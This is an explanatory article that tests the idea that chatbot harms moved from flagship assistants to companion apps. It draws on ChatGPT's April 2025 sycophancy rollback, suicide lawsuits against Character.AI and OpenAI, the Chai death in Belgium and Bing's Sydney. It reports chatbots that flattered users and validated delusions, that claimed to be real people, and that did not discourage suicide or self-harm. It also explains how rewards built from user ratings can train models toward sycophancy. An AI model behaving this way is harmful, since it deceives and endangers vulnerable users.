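# ChatGPT's 2025 sycophancy and wrongful-death cases as evidence against the migration of chatbot harms

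## What does the migration thesis claim, and what would refute it?

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People use them to write, code and look things up, and many also turn to them for company or for advice on troubles they would not take to another person. Families have sued developers over suicides that followed some of these conversations, and news reports have described users who developed delusional beliefs over weeks of chatting.

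The migration thesis claims that serious chatbot harms have moved from flagship assistants to companion apps, smaller developers and new modalities such as generated images and voices. It builds on a common impression that the worst harms happen outside the best-known products. The name is a convenient label that no school of researchers uses for itself. A flagship assistant is a leading developer's main general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. A companion app, such as Character.AI or Chai, is a product built and sold for ongoing social, romantic or role-play conversation with an artificial character. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that some companion services report tens of millions of active users, and it calls their potential risks "underexplored".

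ChatGPT is the hard case for the migration thesis. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that month, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and other families also sued. More and more reports described users whose delusions grew during long conversations with ChatGPT. How much these cases weaken the thesis depends on exactly what it claims.

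### Tay, Sydney and the hardened flagship

Both of the early episodes came from Microsoft. On 23 March 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the voice of a young American woman. Users taught it racist abuse, which it repeated in public, and Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Tay was a research experiment, so it was a flagship failure only in the loose sense that it carried a famous company's name.

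The case of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, fits better. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chat mode that ran partly on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2023) recounted that within days the New York Times had published a front-page conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

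Microsoft gave its first explanation in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It said that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reply in the user's tone. The company also said that it had not fully foreseen people using the chat for "social entertainment", and that a few sessions had run to two hours.

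Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced the remedy, a cap of five turns per session and fifty per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It noted that only about 1% of conversations reached 50 messages. By April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) listed a fuller set of defences, which is roughly what "hardening" a flagship means in practice. Classifiers flagged harmful text in prompts and replies so the system could withhold an answer or change the subject. A "metaprompt" sent the model standing instructions along with each user's message. Red teams tried to provoke bad output before and after release. Engineers also ran simulated conversations and had GPT-4 label them for harmful content, so they could measure the product again whenever it changed.

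However, Microsoft partly relaxed the caps within days because users had asked for longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns a session and sixty chats a day, and planned to raise the daily limit to a hundred. Some people therefore wanted long conversations with a chatbot from the start, even in a search engine.

The scandals that followed often involved products other than the flagship chatbots. They included a Belgian man's death in 2023 after weeks of chatting on Chai, a 2024 lawsuit over a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, and the sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. This selection of events makes the harms appear to migrate, but it omits that image generation, then a new feature, also failed in a flagship product. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced offensive historical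 images.

### Public embarrassment and private harm

Tay and Sydney failed in public. Tay posted to Twitter, and Roose, who talked to Sydney, was a newspaper journalist. Anyone could see that the output was wrong, screenshots spread within hours or days, and the developer had a strong commercial reason to act at once. Private harm has none of these features. It happens to one user in a conversation nobody else reads, it may build over months, and often no outsider learns of it until a relative opens the chat log. The scarcity of new cases like Tay is therefore weak evidence about private harm. It mainly suggests that companies got better at preventing output that makes headlines.

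Private harms are even harder to notice when a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. Training can produce this tendency because developers adjust a model to raise a score, called a reward signal, that may draw on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Someone whose chatbot endorses a hopeless or grandiose belief may well experience this as good service and not complain. Bing had a similar habit of taking on the user's tone. Microsoft's post describing that habit also reported that 71% of testers had given the AI answers a thumbs-up, but an overall approval rate doesn't show which few conversations go badly wrong.

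Microsoft's 1% figure for long conversations matters more when the concern is private harm. To a search company, it meant that a cap would bother almost nobody. But it amounts to ten thousand conversations in every million, and Microsoft had found that the model drifted in long conversations. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, similarly found that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations" with teenagers.

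### Who has argued for it

Nobody appears to have published the strong version of the thesis, that flagship assistants are now largely free of serious harm. Milder versions are easy to find. PBS reported that Common Sense Media had labelled ChatGPT a "moderate risk" for teenagers, with enough guardrails to make it relatively safer than chatbots that companies build as realistic characters or romantic partners. Michael Robb, presenting the organisation's work, listed popular companion platforms, including Character.AI and Replika, all of which it rates "Unacceptable" for under-18s. These ratings compare products at one moment, without any claim that harms have moved between them. The same PBS report covered tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which showed how a savvy teenager could get around ChatGPT's guardrails.

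The best measurement of the gap between companion apps and general assistants comes from Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They had a language model play six invented people in suicidal crisis in 960 conversations with deployed products, each 20 turns long. A second model counted "red flags", meaning harmful behaviours such as validating a harmful belief or standing in for professional care. Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation and general assistants averaged 5.0. Among the general assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1, while Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, which placed it among the companion apps. GPT-5.5 still drew at least one flag in 48.3% of its conversations, which Liao and colleagues attribute to isolated misjudgements. The judge was itself an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's good score deserves a little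 caution. These results are per simulated conversation in mid-2026, and they support the claim that companion apps are riskier, which is different from the claim that harm moved to them.

Claims about actual movement are rarer. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues from incentives that a company that voluntarily builds a safer, less addictive product loses users to competitors that do not. Brookings offers this as a reason for regulation that binds every competitor. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) comes closest to showing such movement. As larger platforms tightened their rules, small developers sought the users those platforms had turned away. "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it," said Dennis Colley, who runs a site called HereHaven. Another developer, Minh Luong, said he gained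 his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. But these users were leaving Character.AI, which is itself a companion app, so the Bureau documented movement within the companion market, from a large firm to small ones.

Complaints about uneven oversight give some support to the "smaller developers" part of the thesis. The *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing* from Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, says that the UK regulator Ofcom has a taskforce for "small but risky" services but has taken little concrete action against them. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on shared safety baselines with smaller platforms, which makes sense only if standards now differ.

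Other writers reject the division into products altogether. An essay in Tech Policy Press criticises a US bill that would bar minors from one category of chatbot. It argues that the category had very little to do with the harm at issue, because "the same drift can happen inside any assistant" a teenager talks to for long enough. Brookings points out that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all offer companion features.

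### Composition, departure and displacement

The claim that chatbot harm has moved could mean any of three things, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

| Version | Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | The share of serious harms outside flagships rose | Other products account for a growing fraction of cases, on a constant method of counting | A flat or falling fraction |
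| Departure | Flagships became largely free of serious harm | Very few serious flagship cases after hardening, even when investigators look hard | A run of well-documented serious cases on a flagship |
| Displacement | Hardening flagships pushed users or harms elsewhere | Users or demand shift to other products when a flagship tightens, and harm follows | Tightening with no outflow, or growth elsewhere that has other causes |

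The composition claim is that O / (F + O) went up, where F is the number of serious harms in a given period that involve flagships and O is the number that involve all other products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F rises from 10 to 20 while O rises from 10 to 60. The outside share rises from 50% to 75% even though flagship harm has doubled. ChatGPT cases, however serious, therefore cannot refute composition by themselves, because they raise F and leave O unknown. A refutation needs counts of both, at two dates at least, from observers who looked equally hard at each kind of product. These counts would be hard to get because they would rely on reports of harm, and some harms take much longer than others to become public.

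Departure is far easier to refute because it requires F to have fallen to nearly nothing. Serious cases on a hardened flagship are direct evidence against it, so a critic doesn't need figures for companion apps or a count of users. The word "largely" allows for occasional exceptions, so refuting it would take a run of cases involving different users over many months, not just one.

Two things can weaken such a run of cases as evidence. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, so the evidence has to concern what the chatbot wrote, not merely the fact that the person used it. A court complaint is also one side's account until a court tests it or the developer concedes the point. A defender of departure might argue instead that flagship harm is rare relative to exposure, meaning the amount of use. That may be true, but it is a different thesis, and anyone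 who adopts it has accepted that the cases are real.

The displacement version adds a causal claim, that stricter flagships led to more harm elsewhere than would have occurred there had they stayed lax. The other two versions do not imply this. If F falls from 30 to 10 while O stays at 10, the outside share doubles from 25% to 50% even if no users move. Companion apps could also have grown because people liked them. Evidence for displacement would show people moving, such as accounts going quiet on one service and opening on another, traffic shifting in the week a rule changes, or users explaining why they left. A death linked to ChatGPT is almost no evidence for or against displacement.

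Some evidence suggests that attachment can outlive a product. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 occasions on which a platform altered or ended users' relationships with an AI, and found that expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal feeling in the related Reddit communities rose immediately afterwards. It cites an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, which found that they often tried to rebuild their companion on another service. Only three of the 19 platforms in the collection were general-purpose, including ChatGPT.

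The evidence on ChatGPT itself is thin. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, includes six who moved their companions off ChatGPT because they thought OpenAI was inconsiderate of users like them. Five chose another general assistant (two Grok, and one each Claude, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat), and the sixth chose a model on their own computer. Moving to another general assistant is not the route the migration thesis describes, although judging by the figures from Liao and colleagues, a move to Grok could still be a move to a riskier product.

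Other users did not think a move was possible. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that participants regarded their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o and from OpenAI's systems. They believed a copy at another company would be somebody else, so they stayed and campaigned to get the old model back.

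## What evidence suggests harms moved to companion apps and smaller developers?

By the end of 2024, chatbot news gave good reason to believe the migration thesis. The best-known deaths involved the companion apps Chai and Character.AI. ChatGPT had far more users, but no death connected with it was nearly as well known. Sydney had embarrassed Microsoft, but there were no reports of a user dying.

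These deaths show that serious harm happened outside the flagship chatbots. They support the claim that harm departed from the flagships only if the flagships also became safer, and the claim that it was displaced only if stricter flagships caused some of the harm elsewhere.

### A death in Belgium

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking to Eliza, a chatbot on Chai. La Libre had seen the chat logs that his widow found. Belga News Agency summarised the report in *We will live as one in heaven*. The man was already very anxious about climate change, and Eliza followed his reasoning and seemed to deepen his worries. It promised to stay with him "forever", and when he wrote about suicide, it did not try to dissuade him. His widow had worried about his mental state before the intense conversations began, but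 she was convinced, and his psychiatrist agreed, that he would still be alive without them.

There is good evidence of what the chatbot wrote because a newspaper read the logs. The evidence about cause is weaker because it rests on the judgement of two people who knew him well. Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI researcher who discussed the exchanges with La Libre, thought the first ones were fairly standard for a chatbot. The problems came later, much as Bing's chatbot had drifted in long sessions.

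Chai's founders accepted that they had shaped Eliza's manner. They took GPT-J, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI, and trained it further, partly on human feedback. In Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023), co-founder Thomas Rianlan credited the company with "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging". After the death, Chai added a message directing people who mentioned suicide to help, but Vice's reporters still got very harmful answers when they tested the app. In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator reported that when Chai detected messages about self-harm, it did not refer users to any source of help. This record supports the claim that some smaller developers have weaker safeguards.

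However, the dates don't suggest migration. The man died "a few weeks" before La Libre's report, after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, so he probably started around January 2023. Microsoft opened its Bing preview in February and capped the length of chats later. He was therefore probably using Chai before Microsoft restricted Bing, and neither Belga nor Vice describes him switching from another chatbot.

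Vice drew one contrast that helps the migration thesis. Eliza presented itself as having emotions, while OpenAI and Google had trained ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, not to do so. But the same article noted that Bing had told users "I want to be alive", so at least one large company's chatbot was making emotional claims in the same months as Eliza.

### Two deaths after use of Character.AI

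Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. She had talked every day for about three months to "Hero", a Character.AI chatbot based on a video game character, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1209*. Her family sued in September 2025. They allege that she told the chatbot several times that she planned to take her own life and that it offered no resources or help, The Star reported in *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* (2025). CBS News journalists read more than 300 pages of her conversations. Her parents said they had carefully monitored her online life but had never heard of the app.

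Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and most of the public detail comes from the court's summary of her lawsuit in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Garcia alleges that he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones* and sent his last messages to one of them. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

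These two cases fit the thesis better than the Belgian one because both began after Microsoft capped Bing's chats in February 2023. Setzer started using Character.AI that April, and Peralta started that summer. But this sequence doesn't show that the cap led to either case. Setzer sought out characters from a television series, which Bing was never designed to provide. Engadget's *Another lawsuit blames an AI company of complicity in a teenager's suicide* reported her family's allegation that Peralta turned to the chatbot after feeling isolated by her friends. In both accounts, the reasons for wanting a companion would have applied however strict or lax the flagships were.

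On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case go ahead. She allowed the wrongful-death claim but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law, *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide*, 2025). She made no finding about why Setzer died, because a court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim.

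Two parts of her reasoning matter beyond this case. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech, and Conway replied that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage. In the blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman stressed the words "at this stage", since she could later decide otherwise. She also held that Character.AI is a product insofar as Garcia's claims concern the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it, which allows claims for defective design. Garcia's examples included missing age checks and chatbots programmed with human mannerisms. A plaintiff could make the same kind of argument about a flagship assistant.

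Character.AI then announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, starting with a two-hour daily limit that would shrink over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The full ban began on 25 November, according to eSafety, the Australian regulator. Character.AI said the policy went further than its competitors' to protect minors, while lawyers for the families worried about suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on the chatbots. If strict rules push users elsewhere, some of those teenagers may have moved to ChatGPT, which would be the reverse of the migration proposed in the thesis.

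The allegations in these cases may never go to trial. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits, including Garcia's. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. Another of these lawsuits concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and described murdering his parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The settlements covered suits in four states and still needed court approval, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The companies might have settled whether or not they expected to lose.

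### From Google to Character.AI and back

The best evidence that caution at a large company led to harm elsewhere concerns engineers rather than users. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Garcia alleges that they asked to release it to the public in 2021 and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded the company behind Character.AI. Garcia alleges that they left to get around Google's safety protocols while protecting its brand. In August 2024 Google rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to Character.AI's technology. Nolan reported that Shazeer was co-leading Gemini by January 2026.

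If Garcia's account is right, this comes close to displacement, because Google judged a conversational product too risky to release and two of its engineers then built a similar one outside the company. Had Google been less cautious, Character.AI might never have existed. But Google hadn't yet released LaMDA, so there were no users or harms to move from it to Character.AI. Tighter safeguards on ChatGPT can't explain Character.AI's launch either, since Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT.

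The history also makes Character.AI an odd example of a smaller developer. Garcia alleges that the app could not have run without the chips and cloud services Google supplied. Google replied that it neither made nor distributed the app. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue Google as a component maker, again assuming that her account was true.

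### Why companion apps might be more dangerous

These cases suggest that companion apps are prone to causing serious harm because of how their makers design, monetize and oversee them. This argument has four parts, and some are stronger than others.

Persona design is the most convincing evidence. A character that claims to love the user gives them a reason to return and confide. The character is also supposed to stay in role, so it may treat a remark about death as part of the story. In the last exchange that Garcia quotes, her son asked what would happen if he came home right now, and the character encouraged him to do so as part of their romance. She also alleges that Character.AI's characters stutter to seem nervous, appear to type, and often insist that they are real people. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that the design also included memory that captured "a psychiatric profile of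 our kids".

However, companion apps are no longer the only chatbots with memory and a human manner. Nolan reported that some experts trace emotional bonds to features of chatbots in general, including long conversations and remembered personal details. With Sydney, a search engine produced a persona that nobody had tried to sell. Persona design makes this behaviour more likely and more constant, but flagship chatbots can also show it.

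The argument from revenue is weaker. Chai offers a free, ad-funded version, so it earns more when people chat for longer. Character.AI charged $9.99 a month for a premium version with faster replies and exclusive content, which Setzer bought. That fee doesn't rise with use, but a user who is attached to a character is less likely to cancel. OpenAI also sells monthly subscriptions to ChatGPT, so it has a similar reason to keep people coming back. Users' attachment didn't keep Character.AI out of bankruptcy, which it filed for in October 2026, citing high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

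Companies rarely publish the size of their safety teams, so the evidence for the third part is indirect and consists mostly of safeguards that were added late. Chai introduced its crisis message after the Belgian death. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s and a notice after an hour of continuous use. This supports the argument in Chai's case, but Character.AI had experienced founders, help from Google, and $193 million raised over two funding rounds by March 2023, so it could have afforded earlier safeguards. Its later ban for under-18s also shows that a smaller company can adopt a stricter rule than a larger one when lawsuits give it reason to.

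Less outside testing would hide harm. Peralta's parents had never heard of the app, so they couldn't look for trouble on it, whereas a parent would be less likely to overlook ChatGPT. Chai received little public scrutiny until La Libre's report. If outsiders pay less attention to small apps, public cases understate those apps' share of harm, which supports the composition version of the thesis.

Character.AI, however, attracted legal attention early. Garcia sued it ten months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. In January 2026, Kentucky also sued Character.AI, in the first chatbot-harm suit by a US state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs, so officials were no longer treating the problem as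 limited to companion apps.

All four parts of the argument could have applied to Character.AI when it opened in 2022. They help explain why an hour on a companion app may be riskier than an hour on ChatGPT. They are also reasons to expect more harm as more people use such apps, but not to expect less harm on ChatGPT.

### Meta's persona and xAI's images

Meta fits the thesis only partly. In August 2025 journalists reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had been having romantic chats with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying for a train to meet it, and died of his injuries on 28 March 2025. He had had episodes of confusion that year, and his family had tried to stop him from going.

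Billie was a companion-style character, so the death supports the view that personas are dangerous. But Meta, which offered Billie, is one of the largest technology companies in the world, so the death also counts against the view that the danger lies with smaller developers. The kind of product explains more in this case than the size of the company, since Meta's resources did not prevent it from offering a character that claimed to be a real woman.

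xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a test case for the idea that harm moved to new modalities. In July 2025 it added animated companion characters to Grok, its general-purpose chatbot. In January 2026, Nolan reported in Fortune that Musk had restricted Grok's image tools after "a wave of non-consensual deepfakes of women and children". Deepfakes are realistic fake images of real people, so they can harm people who have never used Grok.

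This was serious harm in a newer modality, but it happened in a product that xAI presents as its main assistant. If xAI counts as a leading developer, the scandal was a flagship failure, like Gemini's trouble with historical images but much more serious. If it doesn't, the scandal adds to the harm outside flagships. Either way, it isn't evidence of whether private conversations on ChatGPT had become safer. It involved different victims and a different kind of harm, and one kind of abuse can rise without the other falling.

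### The order of the deaths

The dates of the deaths and of the first public reports provide a rough check on whether harms moved from flagship chatbots to companion apps. The table includes Raine's death for comparison.

| Person | Product | Death | First widely reported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man | Chai | Early 2023 | March 2023 | A few weeks |
| Juliana Peralta | Character.AI | November 2023 | September 2025 | 22 months |
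| Sewell Setzer III | Character.AI | February 2024 | October 2024 | About 8 months |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Meta's Big sis Billie | March 2025 | August 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
| Adam Raine | ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 to 5 months |

The three earliest deaths all involved companion apps, and the ChatGPT case came last. If harms had migrated from flagships, we would expect the reverse order and a rising share of cases outside flagships, but in this table that share starts at 100% and can only fall. Five cases are too few for a percentage to mean much, though, and the table leaves out many later suits. Peralta's death also took a long time to become widely known, so other deaths from 2023 or 2024 linked to any chatbot, including ChatGPT, could still come to light.

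Nobody has documented an earlier run of serious private harm on flagship chatbots that later declined, so the deaths linked to Chai and Character.AI look like new harms on new products. The flagships' worst period may have been the brief one around Sydney, and hardening them may have prevented deaths. But Sydney's known failures were mostly strange or hostile conversations that users made public.

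404 Media's reporting on Austin Gordon, whose mother sued OpenAI over his death, offers a small hint that ChatGPT was more reserved while Peralta and Setzer were using Character.AI. On Valentine's Day 2024, two weeks before Setzer died, Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it, to see how it would reply. It answered, "I appreciate you too." In 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, he wrote to it about a breakup, and it offered to "hold this confusion with you, for as long as you want". Two replies to one man can't establish a trend, but if they were typical, ChatGPT became more like a companion app in the year after Setzer's death.

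## What did the April 2025 rollback fix?

ChatGPT grew warmer partly because OpenAI wanted it to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the company's Model Behavior team, which looks after the chatbot's tone, had over the years turned "a prudent robot" into "a warm, empathetic friend". OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. The company withdrew the flattering update of late April 2025 and restored an older version, so how much the rollback fixed depends on how that version behaved.

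### Five days in April

In a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave most of the technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, ChatGPT's equivalent of Bing's metaprompt. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first, then paying users, according to a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder (2025).

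Some of the replies users shared were silly. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Others were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected several, including one to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the chatbot began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. Fortune described a screenshot in which ChatGPT encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". Bloomberg's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them.

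Most of these examples came from users who chose what to post, and some had set out to provoke a bad answer, so the examples can't show how often ChatGPT replied like this. But OpenAI admitted that the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", and linked this behaviour to mental health risks.

### How training can reward flattery

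OpenAI's account of its training explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. The company first fine-tunes its text-predicting base model on ideal replies from people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Each score combines several signals about whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The engineers decide how much weight each signal gets, and the model learns whatever behaviour the combined score favours.

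The April update changed how ChatGPT handled user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

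The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this can work. A user tells ChatGPT that his colleagues are plotting against him and that he plans to confront them tomorrow. A cautious reply asks what he has seen and suggests other explanations. A flattering reply praises his instincts and urges him on. The primary signal gives the cautious reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. For user approval, the cautious reply scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If *w* is the weight on approval, then:

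total score = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score

| Invented training set-up | Cautious reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only (*w* = 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | Cautious |
| Some weight on approval (*w* = 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.69 | Cautious |
| More weight on approval (*w* = 0.4) | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |
| *w* = 0.3, plus better memory | 0.71 | 0.72 | Flattering |

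The ranking reverses once *w* passes one third. The primary signal still scores the cautious reply higher by the same margin, but that margin now counts for less.

The last row shows how two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose better memory lets the flattering reply mention something the user was proud of last month, which raises its approval score from 0.9 to 1.0. This makes no difference when approval has no weight, but it puts the flattering reply ahead when the weight is 0.3. An engineer who tested the approval signal and the memory feature separately would have seen the cautious reply win both times.

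OpenAI gave no actual weights, so the example shows only that its explanation makes sense. The Times's sources supported the main point, saying that staff who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

The evidence about memory is weaker. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows AI closely, had already suspected the memory feature. He was also surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs ratings in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. However, OpenAI's first post described such ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so the change in April was probably the separate signal from ratings, or the weight given to it.

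The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text. In his version, the original prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and match the user's "vibe". The replacement told it to be direct and avoid "sycophantic flattery". If his text is genuine, OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone, which Microsoft had identified as a problem in Bing two years earlier.

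### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI checked each candidate model in four main ways before launch. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that test areas such as maths, coding, chat performance and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch but mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user and how it answered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what they called a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

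The offline evaluations looked good partly because none specifically tracked sycophancy, and a model can do well on maths problems while still praising a terrible plan.

The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured whether users liked the replies, and the new reward signal had trained the model to write replies that users liked. A model could therefore score well by flattering users, so the test was useful for measuring the update's popularity but was a poor check for sycophancy.

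According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH internally, did best in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. How often people returned had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, whose product team needed to know whether people found the chatbot useful.

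The Model Behavior team thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. OpenAI launched it anyway and later said that was "the wrong call".

The company and the Times differ over how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. If the employees are right, OpenAI's own specialists had named the problem before the launch. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously, so its account is broadly sourced, but outsiders can't read the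 Slack messages.

Anthropic, a rival developer, had already built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had instructed its own models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec. OpenAI was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of its launch process. The company said it reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks, and that deeply personal advice had not been a "primary focus" when fewer people used ChatGPT for it.

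Georgetown Law adds that OpenAI had lost many of its safety researchers over the previous year, and that the Financial Times had reported that same month on cuts to the time and resources for safety testing. These cuts may have made mistakes more likely. But a longer testing period wouldn't have helped much if nobody used it to measure sycophancy.

### The version that came back

OpenAI said only that it had restored "an earlier version" of GPT-4o with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times identify that version as GG, an update from late March 2025. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. The Times account is more convincing because it draws on people inside the company and explains that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths,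 science and coding.

There are good reasons to think GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying", so he didn't think the problem had started with HH. The Times reported that GG was one of the updates he meant.

There were also warnings before HH was released to the public. In March, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Since GG came out only in late March, some of these conversations may have involved the version before it, in which case restoring GG could not have removed the original problem.

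This evidence comes from insiders and users. No one has published a sycophancy score for GG, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much better it was than HH. It was probably better in the most obvious cases. For example, when a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether she was a god, it sensibly answered that no evidence supported this in a literal sense.

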